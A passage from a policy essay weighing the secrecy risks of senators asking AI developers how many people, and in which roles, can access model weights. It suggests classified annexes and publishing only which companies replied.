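The objection about secrecy is more serious. A foreign intelligence service would like to know how many people can reach a developer's weights and which roles the company considers most sensitive. If a company told the senators that three Chinese nationals had access and the figure became public, the Chinese government would know to look for three people, and their colleagues might guess who they were.

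Congress is not an especially safe place to keep such answers. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for both chambers, disclosed a breach of its network in November 2025. Replies from nine developers in one committee's files would be an attractive target for hackers. Members can also reveal what they learn, and the Constitution protects them from lawsuits over anything they say in debate.

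Committees already have ways to limit the damage. The November report has a classified annex, and a committee could treat the answers about weights similarly, taking exact numbers and roles in a closed session and publishing only broad ranges. But if everything stayed secret, voters could not tell whether a company had answered. The senators could at least publish which of the nine companies replied, when they replied, and which questions they declined to answer, since this would give a spy almost no information.
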